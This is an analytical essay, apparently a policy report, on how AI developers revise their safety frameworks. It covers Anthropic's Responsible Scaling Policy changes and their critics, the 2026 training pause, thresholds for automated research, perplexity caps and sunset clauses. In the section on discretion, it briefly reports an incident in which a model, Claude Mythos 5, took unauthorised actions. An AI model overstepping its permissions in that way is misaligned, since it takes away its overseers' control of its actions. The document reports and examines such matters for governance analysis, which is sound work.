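Karnofsky takes significant responsibility for version 3.0. He thinks the old policy had design flaws, and he does not present the change as a sad necessity. In 2023 he helped the evaluation organisation METR develop the idea of such policies. They were meant to push companies to work urgently on safeguards, to test practices that regulators might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. Bringing about a voluntary pause was not a core goal. He accepts that the policy gave many people the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for this. He would have pushed for a much less ambitious first version if he had known how hard people would find it to accept later changes.

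In his account, the old table of thresholds and safeguards was meant to describe what would make AI safe worldwide, provide a structure for assessing risk in public, and serve as one company's work plan. Version 3.0 moves these functions to the industry recommendations, the Risk Reports and the roadmap, respectively.

He judges the work plan by its results. The requirement to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) was difficult but achievable. It led many teams with other priorities to cooperate on filters for questions about weapons, and he believes Anthropic would not have become as robust without something very like the RSP. The security requirement had mixed effects. It built the company's capacity, but may have drawn attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

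Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the abilities relevant to the next level up within two years, and people generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves by then. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down to much the same degree. Staff could either pursue long shots or make gradual improvements and hope that the deadline did not arrive. He concluded that a target motivates people most when it is ambitious and within reach.

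His second argument is that the policy made it harder to assess risk honestly. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a pause that could badly damage the company and, in his view, bring little public benefit. This created enormous pressure to find that models lacked the abilities in question, or that safeguards were on track. He says he felt this pressure, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He expects a Risk Report to be easier to write honestly because it only has to describe the level of risk, whatever it is.

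Karnofsky's third argument concerns the "grey zone", his term for the period when a company can no longer show that a model is safe but cannot yet convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable work including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused in the meantime would look deluded and alarmist, and that some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity. He can imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right, but they depend on politics and on which evidence people find persuasive, and he has very little confidence that anyone can write them down in advance.

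He would therefore like people to judge a revision on its merits and not presume it is bad because it loosens a commitment. He thinks it should be hard to change a good policy for a bad reason, but that not every change should be hard. He wants some friction and says there was plenty, since he began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025, a year before it appeared. He also thinks that waiting until the last possible moment would have looked worse.

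Not all of these arguments count against commitments in general. The higher security levels were based on what would make risk low, without regard to whether a company could reach them in time, and a rule with an achievable requirement would have avoided that flaw. The grey zone, where neither safety nor danger has been proven, is harder to design around. A rule that stops development when safety is unproven will apply early, on evidence that may persuade nobody outside the company, while one that waits for proof of danger may apply too late.

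The argument about pressure also applies to the revision itself. If the prospect of a pause could distort how a developer reads test results, it could also distort the developer's judgement about whether the pause commitment was sensible. Karnofsky would have to reply that a public document with published reasons is easier to examine than a reading of test scores, and in this case outsiders could examine the document.

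### Critics and a mixed verdict

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to version 2.2 within days of the Opus 4 launch. He appreciated the new protections but argued that a company should not weaken a requirement at the last minute so that it can meet it, because a safety policy is supposed to make the company adapt to its requirements. This objection does not depend on whether employees with access to the weights were a serious threat. Outsiders learn less about the company's security from even a sensible exclusion if the company adds it just before it has to meet the standard.

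In the same week, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported that Anthropic had released a model under ASL-3 without defining ASL-4, contrary to its 2023 promise. The promise mattered because it would have made the company decide what the next danger looked like and how to respond before the danger was close enough to make that response expensive. GovAI later noted that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards before dropping them in version 3.0. Lovely's report therefore also bears on the later rewrite, because by the time Karnofsky was describing the next level as daunting and abstract, the company had already missed its deadline for making it concrete.

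Karnofsky would judge each change on its merits, which is difficult without the company's private knowledge. Outsiders can see when a rule changed, what was deleted and whether the company benefits. With only that information, they can reasonably be somewhat suspicious when a company loosens a rule in a way that benefits it, even if many such changes turn out to be good.

GovAI started out rather negative about version 3.0 and became more positive on a closer look. It compares three courses that Anthropic could have taken:

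- keep the pause commitment and honour it, at the cost of falling behind
- keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt the company to argue that the extra risk from its own models was small
- drop it openly, explain why and add other measures

It prefers the third, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep. It had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

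But GovAI has substantial reservations. A company that breaks a pause commitment attracts scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. GovAI does not expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that admits to unacceptable risk but justifies deployment anyway, and it thinks the change makes such a deployment more likely. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and independent review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. GovAI argues that Anthropic could easily have made further promises, such as minimum staffing for the goals in its roadmap. It adds that if the real obstacle is that no company can act alone, Anthropic's reasoning implies that it should push harder for regulation.

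GovAI also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without copying the new reports.

### The July 2026 review of the industry

In July 2026, the public radio station WBUR reported that leading AI companies had "quietly backed away" from safety protocols (*Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026). The report covered the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the fourth edition of a regular assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks.

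The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey, which five completed. They organized the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about, using absolute standards and weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

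No company scored higher than Anthropic, which received a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4). OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. The Future of Life Institute found that all three, along with Meta, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel objected in particular to conditions that let a company apply its rules less strictly when its competitors are lax, since every company can then wait for the others. It recommended that Anthropic reverse the change in version 3.0.

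Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, told Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that OpenAI had attached conditions to its commitments similar to Anthropic's, and that Google DeepMind and Meta had "voided those commitments entirely". She also said that companies would keep taking back their promises.

The finding about pause pledges is the best-supported part of the index, because anyone can compare the old and new texts, and both Karnofsky and GovAI agree that Anthropic removed the pledge language. The grades are weaker evidence, since the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' self-reports and that the reviewers' backgrounds affect their judgements. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and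 that several prominent panel members share its concerns.

The grades also cover too much to isolate the effect of one revision. Anthropic's overall grade was C+ in the winter 2025 edition, before version 3.0, and remained C+ afterwards. The panel that criticised Anthropic's retreat also gave its safety framework a B−, the highest mark any company received for its framework.

"Quietly" is also a poor description of how Anthropic released version 3.0. Anthropic called it a comprehensive rewrite and published its reasons, and the person who led the work defended it at length. The word much better describes how the promise disappeared in version 2.1.

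The four companies that moved in the same direction were under the same competitive pressure and could have reached similar conditions without copying each other. GovAI feared that Anthropic would lead the others astray, but the dates do not fit that explanation well for OpenAI, which adopted its provision on rival releases in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0. Anthropic's own escape clause had mentioned less careful competitors since October 2024.

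### Discretion used to slow down

Anthropic has also used its discretion to act more cautiously. In late July 2026 the company reported two security incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company then stopped training unreleased models for several weeks and became the second of the leading developers to disclose such a pause.

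On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). No particular incident led to the pause. The company also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its models, meaning how reliably they do what their developers intend. It moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects. Customers could still use the existing models.

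Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so great. But in an essay published the same day, he argues that, with AI now overtaking people in one field after another, developers should slow down enough to get through this period safely. He proposes legislation that would include outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic intends its actions to show that it believes in these principles, and it hopes to "formalize" them over time.

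Anthropic's RSP did not require the pause, and Amodei calls the company's actions voluntary and unilateral. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had stated that it had met its threshold for automated research, but under version 3.0 this obliged it to pursue the relevant goals in the roadmap, not to pause. Anthropic had clarified in version 3.1, in April, that it could stop development whenever it thought fit, even if the RSP did not call for it, and the pause relied on that discretion.

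Work is due to restart in January, but setting a date does not settle how secure the weights must be by then. In its July index, the Future of Life Institute had criticized companies calling for a coordinated pause for not defining what would trigger it, what would lift it and who would decide. It had also complained that no company would commit to moving first. Anthropic moved first in November without having made such a commitment.

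This is good evidence for one part of Karnofsky's argument, that a slowdown might be right in circumstances nobody could specify beforehand. His company found such circumstances within a year. It also counts against Nong's description of the policy, which was that Anthropic would consider pausing only if its competitors did the same. Nong may have been right about what Anthropic had promised, but the company acted differently.

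Nobody could foresee Anthropic's pause, so neither engineers nor rivals could plan around it, and it did not provide the benefits of a commitment. Anthropic can also end the pause as freely as it began it. The company loosened its written commitments in February and tightened its conduct in November, but others could rely only on the written commitments.

It is also unclear how much the company gave up. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose on the news and that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community. Investors evidently did not see a delay of this size as ruinous. That is some reason to question the claim that Anthropic cannot slow down alone, though Karnofsky had been talking about pauses that might last for years. Outside pressure, such as this criticism, can push discretionary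 decisions towards caution as well as away from it.

### Judging discretion without a comparison

No developer has bound itself to change its framework only when observations named in advance occur, so nobody can compare Anthropic's record with that of a similar company that did. Anthropic's own history doesn't allow a before-and-after comparison either, because it had general discretion to revise its framework throughout.

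The timing of a revision is weaker evidence of motive than it seems. Suppose that a company launches a model every 60 days and revises its policy on random dates. Each revision has an 8 in 60 chance, about 13%, of falling within the eight days before a launch. Over eight revisions, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − (52/60)⁸, or about 68%. A company that ignored launches when choosing its revision dates would therefore probably produce a coincidence like version 2.2 eventually. The content of version 2.2 is more suspicious than its timing, because Anthropic narrowed the standard that it was about to announce it had met. Internal drafts might show whether staff proposed the footnote before or after they knew what the launch would require.

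Counting good and bad revisions does not help much either, because people disagree about which are which. Suppose again that keeping an outdated rule does 10 units of harm and dropping a sound one does 40. Version 3.0 prevented 10 units of harm if Karnofsky is right that the pause commitment was a mistake from the start, but caused 40 if the critics are right. Whether the most important revision in the record counts for or against discretion would then depend on what the person counting already thought of pauses. The harm the commitment was meant to prevent might also be years away, or might never happen under either policy.

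Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy had an escape clause that set out when the company could lower its safeguards and what it would do in return, but the company also had a general power to revise the policy. When it decided that the safeguards were unworkable, it used that power to rewrite the policy and did not try to show that the clause's condition had been met. A company that kept the same general power could bypass a revision trigger in the same way.

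## Can the observations that would justify a change be named in advance?

A revision trigger settles in advance several matters that discretionary review leaves until the time comes. To be usable, it has to name:

- the quantity to measure
- the value that counts
- the source of the data
- who declares the condition met
- the change that follows
- a fallback in case the measure stops working

The imaginary developer with the pathogen filter reserved the right to drop it if two laboratory trials found that novices with an unfiltered model did no better than novices with a search engine. This condition specifies what to measure and what would change, but not how large the trials must be, and small trials can miss real effects. Suppose that 20% of novices finish the laboratory work with a search engine and 30% finish it with the model. A trial with 40 people in each group would detect a statistically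 significant difference less than one time in five. Two such trials would both fail to detect one about two times in three, and the developer could then drop a filter it still needed.

### An illustrative trigger

The wording below is an illustration with invented numbers. It fills in all six parts for the same filter.

| Part | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Quantity | "The share of novices who complete a set of laboratory tasks with a harmless organism. We compare novices who use our most capable model without its filter with novices who use only a search engine." |
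| Value | "In each of the first two trials, with at least 250 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the model's benefit lies entirely below 10 percentage points." |
| Data source | "Two laboratories with no financial interest in our company run the trials. They publish their plans beforehand and all their results afterwards." |
| Who declares | "The biosafety panel named in this policy announces within 30 days of the second result whether the trials meet the condition." |
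| Change | "If they do, we may drop the filter for models no more capable than the one in the trials. If either trial's interval lies entirely above 10 points, we must extend the filter to our smaller models." |
| Fallback | "If the trials cannot go ahead, or the panel finds that the tasks no longer resemble the real danger, the filter stays and we propose a new measure within 90 days." |

A confidence interval is the range of effects that are plausible given a trial's data. The whole range must be below 10 points, so the developer must show that any benefit is small, and an undersized trial now makes this harder.

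Suppose again that 20% of novices succeed with a search engine. If the model gives no extra help, each trial has about an 80% chance of meeting the condition, and both will meet it about 64% of the time. If the model raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, the chance falls to 2.5% for each trial and about 1 in 1,600 for both. The developer would therefore keep a needless filter about a third of the time, and would hardly ever drop one that was preventing this much help. These odds account only for chance variation. If the laboratory tasks are a poor stand-in for making a weapon, both trials can meet the condition even when the model would help someone make one.

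The trials would need a thousand novices and probably several months, during which the developer might release a more capable model that the results do not cover. The developer would also have to promise not to drop the filter in any other way. Without that promise, it could ignore the trials and drop the filter under its general power to revise the policy. Anthropic used that kind of power when it rewrote its safeguards without invoking its escape clause.

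### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

Many dangers are hard to test in a trial. Since 2024 Anthropic has been trying to word a condition for one of them, the point at which AI begins to speed up its own development. This condition triggers safeguards rather than a revision of the rules, but anyone writing a revision trigger would face the same wording problems.

Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In 2024 the company demoted this to a checkpoint that prompts further testing. It said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and no longer thought these abilities called for ASL-3 safeguards. At the same time, it added a threshold for AI research, which it split in two in 2025 and then worded three different ways within five months of 2026.

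| In force from | What has to happen | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 (3.0) | A model could compress two years of AI progress into one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| April 2026 (3.1) | Anthropic observes or expects a doubled rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation, that could lead to further acceleration | The rate it would expect without significant help from AI |
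| July 2026 (3.4) | The same doubling, on a trend that seems likely to lead to further acceleration | Both that rate and the fastest extended progress it has observed without significant help from AI |

The April and July versions would also be met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

A precise value is no use if people disagree about which quantity it applies to. The wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contained a number and a range of dates, but readers noticed that it did not make clear what had to double.

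Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled which quantity to measure and changed the baseline from progress without AI's help to progress from 2018 to 2024. The 2018 to 2024 rate can be found in records, at least in principle, while the rate without AI can only be guessed. The old baseline also produced a case that the company had not considered. Suppose that a capability index used to rise by 10 points a year. Other sources of progress then weaken, so that without AI it would rise by only 5, but AI's help keeps it at 10. Under the April wording, Anthropic would arguably have crossed the threshold, because the rate is double what it would have been without AI, even though progress is no faster than before.

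Anthropic decided in July that this should not count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. Under the new wording, progress in the example would have to reach 20 points a year to count. The company found the flaw by discussing hypothetical cases, which anyone writing a trigger could do before publishing it. Anthropic admits in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

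The July wording still leaves a large question about the baseline. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. If that faster pace counts as free of significant help from AI, it is the baseline, and progress must reach 2 × 1.9 = 3.8 times the older pace to meet the threshold on this index. If AI was already helping significantly, the older pace is the baseline and 2 times that pace may be enough. Someone therefore has to decide when AI's help became significant.

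Anthropic was close to the threshold when it made these decisions. Zinner notes that the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 in its August risk report, and that METR later calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Nobody can measure AI progress accurately enough to tell 1.97 from 2.

### Meeting a threshold by expectation

The November determination depended on the word "expects". Zinner compares three versions of a paragraph in Anthropic's filings for its sale of shares. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that it had previously failed to notice one in time. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold.

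A good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend may act only once the acceleration is well under way. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a score. As it stands, no later event could show that the determination was wrong, because the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts from the material that METR could publish.

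A trigger can take expectations into account and still be checkable if it requires a dated forecast. For example, Anthropic could have forecast that its capability index would rise by at least 30 points in the next twelve months, and promised to report the result. Readers would have to trust the forecast at first, but over time they would learn how accurate the company's forecasts were.

### Conditions that depend on rivals

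Appendix A of the RSP sets out what Anthropic will do in response to its competitors. Two of the three commitments can require a delay, and both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross the automated-research threshold. Each time Anthropic reworded the threshold, it therefore also changed when these commitments could apply.

One commitment is to delay as needed while the developer has a clear lead. If the developer instead has strong evidence that all competitors at this level can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk, it must match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can. The remaining commitment, to try to match a rival's better safeguard at similar cost, does not necessarily involve delay.

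If even one careless rival were close behind Anthropic, neither commitment to delay would apply, because Anthropic would not have a clear lead and not all its competitors would be careful. Even if they were all careful, Anthropic would need strong evidence about each of them. With four competitors, and an independent 80% chance of getting good enough evidence about each, it would have enough evidence about all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

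OpenAI's provision on rival releases reverses the burden of proof. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires the company to confirm that the risk landscape has changed before it relaxes its own requirements. The company must also disclose the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival.

If OpenAI can't establish what a rival has done, it keeps its own safeguards, whereas Anthropic's commitments to delay don't apply if Anthropic can't establish this. OpenAI's arrangement is therefore more cautious under the same uncertainty, although it allows safeguards to be loosened and Anthropic's commitments only ever require more care.

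OpenAI's provision still lacks several parts of a usable trigger. OpenAI itself confirms the facts and judges the risk. The rival's level of safeguards limits how far OpenAI can lower its own, but nothing in the provision requires OpenAI to restore them if the rival improves. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 10, and OpenAI stands at 8 when a rival releases a dangerous model at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 if it judged that this added little to the overall risk. Any other company with the same provision could do likewise, so one developer's weak safeguards could lead several others to weaken theirs.

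*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who thinks the provision foreshadows such a race to the bottom and shows that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. The requirement to assess overall risk is the main defence against this, but it is the hardest for an outsider to check. A company can nearly always argue that another dangerous model adds little to the existing danger.

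In 2026 OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A rewrite of the framework, reported in August of that year, was an opportunity for the company to add an outside check or a duty to restore safeguards.

### The Bank of England's 7% threshold

A published statistic would avoid many of these arguments about evidence. The Bank of England used one in August 2013, when its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates, announced that it did not intend to raise its main rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment, then 7.8%, had fallen to 7%. The Bank explained the policy in *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance*, published with that month's *Inflation Report*.

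The guidance had nearly every part of a usable trigger. The quantity was the headline unemployment rate from the Labour Force Survey. The Office for National Statistics published it every month, so the Bank neither collected the data nor had to declare the result. The Bank also listed three conditions, which it called knockouts, under which the guidance would cease to apply:

- the Committee judged that inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be at least half a percentage point above the 2% target
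- the public's medium-term expectations of inflation were no longer sufficiently well anchored
- the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, a separate body, judged that low interest rates posed a significant threat to financial stability that regulators could not otherwise contain

Members of the Monetary Policy Committee disagreed even about these conditions. One of the nine, Martin Weale, voted against the guidance because he wanted a shorter time horizon for the inflation condition.

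The Bank stressed that reaching the 7% threshold would only lead the Committee to reconsider interest rates, not to raise them automatically. In the terms used for AI safety rules, the threshold was a revision trigger that permitted a change without requiring one.

The Bank's forecast in August 2013 implied that unemployment would take about three years to reach 7%. In January 2014, official figures put it at 7.1%. The economy had grown faster than the Bank expected, and because productivity stayed weak, firms had hired more workers to meet demand. The Committee had chosen unemployment as a sign of spare capacity in the economy. Unemployment had almost reached the threshold, but the Committee still saw plenty of spare capacity and inflation was close to target, so higher rates were not justified.

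In its February 2014 *Inflation Report*, the Bank replaced the 7% threshold before unemployment had reached it. The new guidance set no single numerical threshold. The Committee estimated spare capacity at 1% to 1.5% of national output, expected more of it to be used up before rates rose, and said that any rises would be gradual. Unemployment fell below 7% that spring. The Committee did not raise rates until November 2017, when unemployment was about 4.3%, and that rise only reversed a cut from the year before.

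The Bank's knockouts all dealt with reasons to raise rates sooner, but the surprise was a reason to keep them low for longer. The Bank could do so without breaking its promise because it had committed only to reconsidering rates at the 7% threshold. If it had promised to raise them at that point, it would have had to choose between breaking its word and harming the recovery.

This case suggests that the right observations are hard to name in advance. The Bank had a large staff of economists, decades of data and a statistic it could not manipulate, yet its measure was out of date within six months. AI developers have fewer experts, less data and measures they can more easily manipulate.

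### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI nevertheless proposed a single number for AI in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for perplexity as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A perplexity of 2 means that the next fragment of text is, on average, as hard for the model to predict as a choice between two equally likely options. Researchers often report its natural logarithm, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. Those figures correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1, so a seemingly small improvement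 in prediction accompanied a very large gain in ability.

Under Pachocki's proposal, each developer would promise not to cross a given limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models' behaviour. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one.

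This is a series of revision triggers, in which evidence about safeguards permits a looser limit. It is still mostly an outline, because Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach. Perplexity also does not measure how a model compares with people, so somebody would have to work out which perplexity corresponds to which degree of superiority.

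Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. Loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but Kaplan objects that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes a model capable, be easy to game, and push developers towards reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good results.

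The Rupture Brief reports the figures behind the first objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. The difference in scores came from training whose effects perplexity does not measure. Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining alone would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

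In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much such a cap would still achieve, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

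If the same held for the leading developers, a cap on perplexity would slow progress by about half at most. Over two years, models would gain about 14 points under the cap and 27 without it. Ivanov points out that this may still be worthwhile, but doubts that the estimate would still hold, especially if developers could improve their models only in other ways. They would presumably get better at using those, and the cap would then slow them less.

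Another difficulty, which may be easier to solve, is that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so nobody can compare their figures. Ivanov's main result was much the same whether the test text was code, web pages or other material, so an outside tester could probably test every developer's models on the same recent, unpublished text. Kaplan's post includes a role for outside evaluators working inside the companies, which neither OpenAI essay does.

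### Ways that triggers fail, and remedies

Unemployment in Britain and perplexity in AI are both proxies for things that are harder to observe, and the relationship between a proxy and its target can change. The best available remedy is to write that relationship into the trigger and test it regularly. A limit on perplexity could come with a yearly check of how capable models at that perplexity have become. By Ivanov's estimate, they would be about 7 points more capable each year, so the limit would have to tighten by an equivalent amount to hold capability steady. If the relationship changed much faster than expected, the trigger's fallback rule would apply. The Bank of England had ways to abandon its guidance but no replacement ready, and had to devise one within months.

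Gaming is a danger whenever the party that benefits from a measurement can influence it. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, because it assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, yet it could be extremely capable. A developer could find subtler ways to make a model look weak. This is harder if an outside tester uses secret, changing material. Adding a second measure of a different kind, such as performance on long practical tasks, also helps because the developer would have to fake both results consistently. The same precautions apply to a trigger for loosening, where a developer may be tempted to run many trials and report the favourable ones. The illustrative trigger therefore counts only the first two trials.

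A company may also be reluctant to declare that it has met a condition, particularly if that would oblige it to stop work. Lower thresholds with milder consequences reduce this reluctance, and Anthropic has suggested that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible for automated research. Anthropic's declaration in November fits Karnofsky's view that companies will be more candid when they don't have to pause as a result. But legal risk could also explain it. The company made the declaration in a filing to investors, where misleading omissions can bring liability, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

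Both explanations suggest making it easier to declare that a condition has been met, or attaching more consequences to silence. A trigger can add those consequences with a deadline and a default. If nobody has ruled within 30 days, a condition for tightening the rules would count as met and a condition for loosening them as unmet. The default matters most in what Karnofsky calls the "grey zone", where a company can prove neither safety nor danger.

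Evidence that nobody foresaw is the hardest problem, because no list of conditions can include it. Anthropic gives a version of this difficulty as its reason for not specifying evaluations in advance, and instead asks developers to make a strong argument for safety. That keeps the rule open to any kind of evidence, but two honest people can disagree about whether an argument is strong.

A narrower remedy is to let a developer tighten a rule at any time for any reason but loosen it only through the trigger. The developer could then act freely on unforeseen dangers, but not on unforeseen reasons to loosen the rule, such as discovering that the filter blocks vaccine researchers. In those cases, it could grant only the people affected a temporary exemption, which would lapse after a few months unless the biosafety panel agreed to extend it.

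## Do sunset dates and scheduled reviews keep rules up to date?

If nobody acts before the vaccine researchers' temporary exemption expires, the pathogen filter will apply to them again. An end date on the filter itself would instead remove the filter if nobody renewed it. This difference matters most when the people in charge cannot agree.

### One filter, three defaults

Suppose that the imaginary developer has a board of seven, and that the board needs five votes to renew or change anything. The developer could write a date into its filter rule in three ways:

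- The filter requirement ends on 31 December unless the board renews it.
- The filter requirement is permanent, but vaccine researchers may use the unfiltered model until 31 December, or longer if the board extends their exemption.
- The filter requirement is permanent, and the board re-examines it every December.

If four members favour a strict filter and three oppose it, neither side has five votes. Under the first wording, the filter disappears, although most of the board wanted it. Under the second, the researchers lose their access, and under the third, the filter stays. If four members oppose the filter and three favour it, each wording still leads to the same outcome as before.

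The default also determines who has to produce evidence. Under the first wording, supporters must show that the filter is still needed, which is hard if it has worked, because there are then no disasters to point to. Opponents can also demand a weaker filter in exchange for voting to renew it. Under the second, the researchers must show that their access has been safe, and they have the records to do it. Under the third, anyone who wants a change must argue for it, so an outdated filter could stay in place for many years.

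Sunset dates therefore suit exemptions better than safeguards, if dropping a sound safeguard does more harm than keeping an outdated one. A safeguard that is burdensome and probably useless is a better candidate for an end date.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU AI Act in July 2026, contains one provision that expires by default and another that renews by default. Companies whose systems for generating synthetic media were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with a duty to mark the output. That exemption ended without a vote. The European Commission's power to amend parts of the AI Act lasts for five years but renews for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects at least three months before the end. The Commission must report on the power at least nine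 months before the end, so lawmakers have about six months to read the report and object. This arrangement works much like a scheduled review, despite its end date.

### Review duties now in force

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025), which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, review it at least once a year and update it as appropriate. Developers that don't comply face civil penalties. A developer that reviews its framework each year and finds nothing to change can therefore leave it as it is and still comply.

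The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, combines scheduled reviews with event triggers. Signatories must assess their framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that something, such as a serious incident, has undermined its adequacy or their adherence to it.

Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on a shorter schedule, every three to six months, and published the first in February 2026. Under version 3.4 of its policy, each report describes the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, so its information may be seven months old when the next one appears. Between reports, Anthropic must produce a separate analysis if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish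 one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research.

These reports reassess the danger from the models. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Neither the reports nor the check has to cover whether the policy itself still makes sense, which Anthropic leaves to discretion.

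Anthropic released five versions of its framework in 2026, about 34 days apart on average. It has not gone a full year without a new version since October 2024, so an annual review requirement would not have made any of them come sooner. Such a requirement matters more for a developer that would otherwise leave its framework alone, but even then it guarantees only that the framework gets reviewed.

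### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic also sets deadlines for improving its safeguards. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) lists goals with target dates and logs every change. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) preserves the original wording of goals that Anthropic has completed, changed or dropped.

| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three long-shot security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
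| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Inventory and cost analysis for an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as fulfilled on 8 July |
| Prototype for proving which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Checks that training follows Claude's constitution, the public statement of how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved; retired on 19 October |
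| Find jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

By its own account, Anthropic met five of the seven goals early or within about a week of the first target date. Ten days before the secure research environment was due, it moved the deadline, explaining that it had shifted resources to a broader set of security improvements that it expected to do more good. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. Anthropic promises to try to avoid weakening a goal simply because it can't meet it, but that promise doesn't cover a change of priorities, which a company running late can usually cite.

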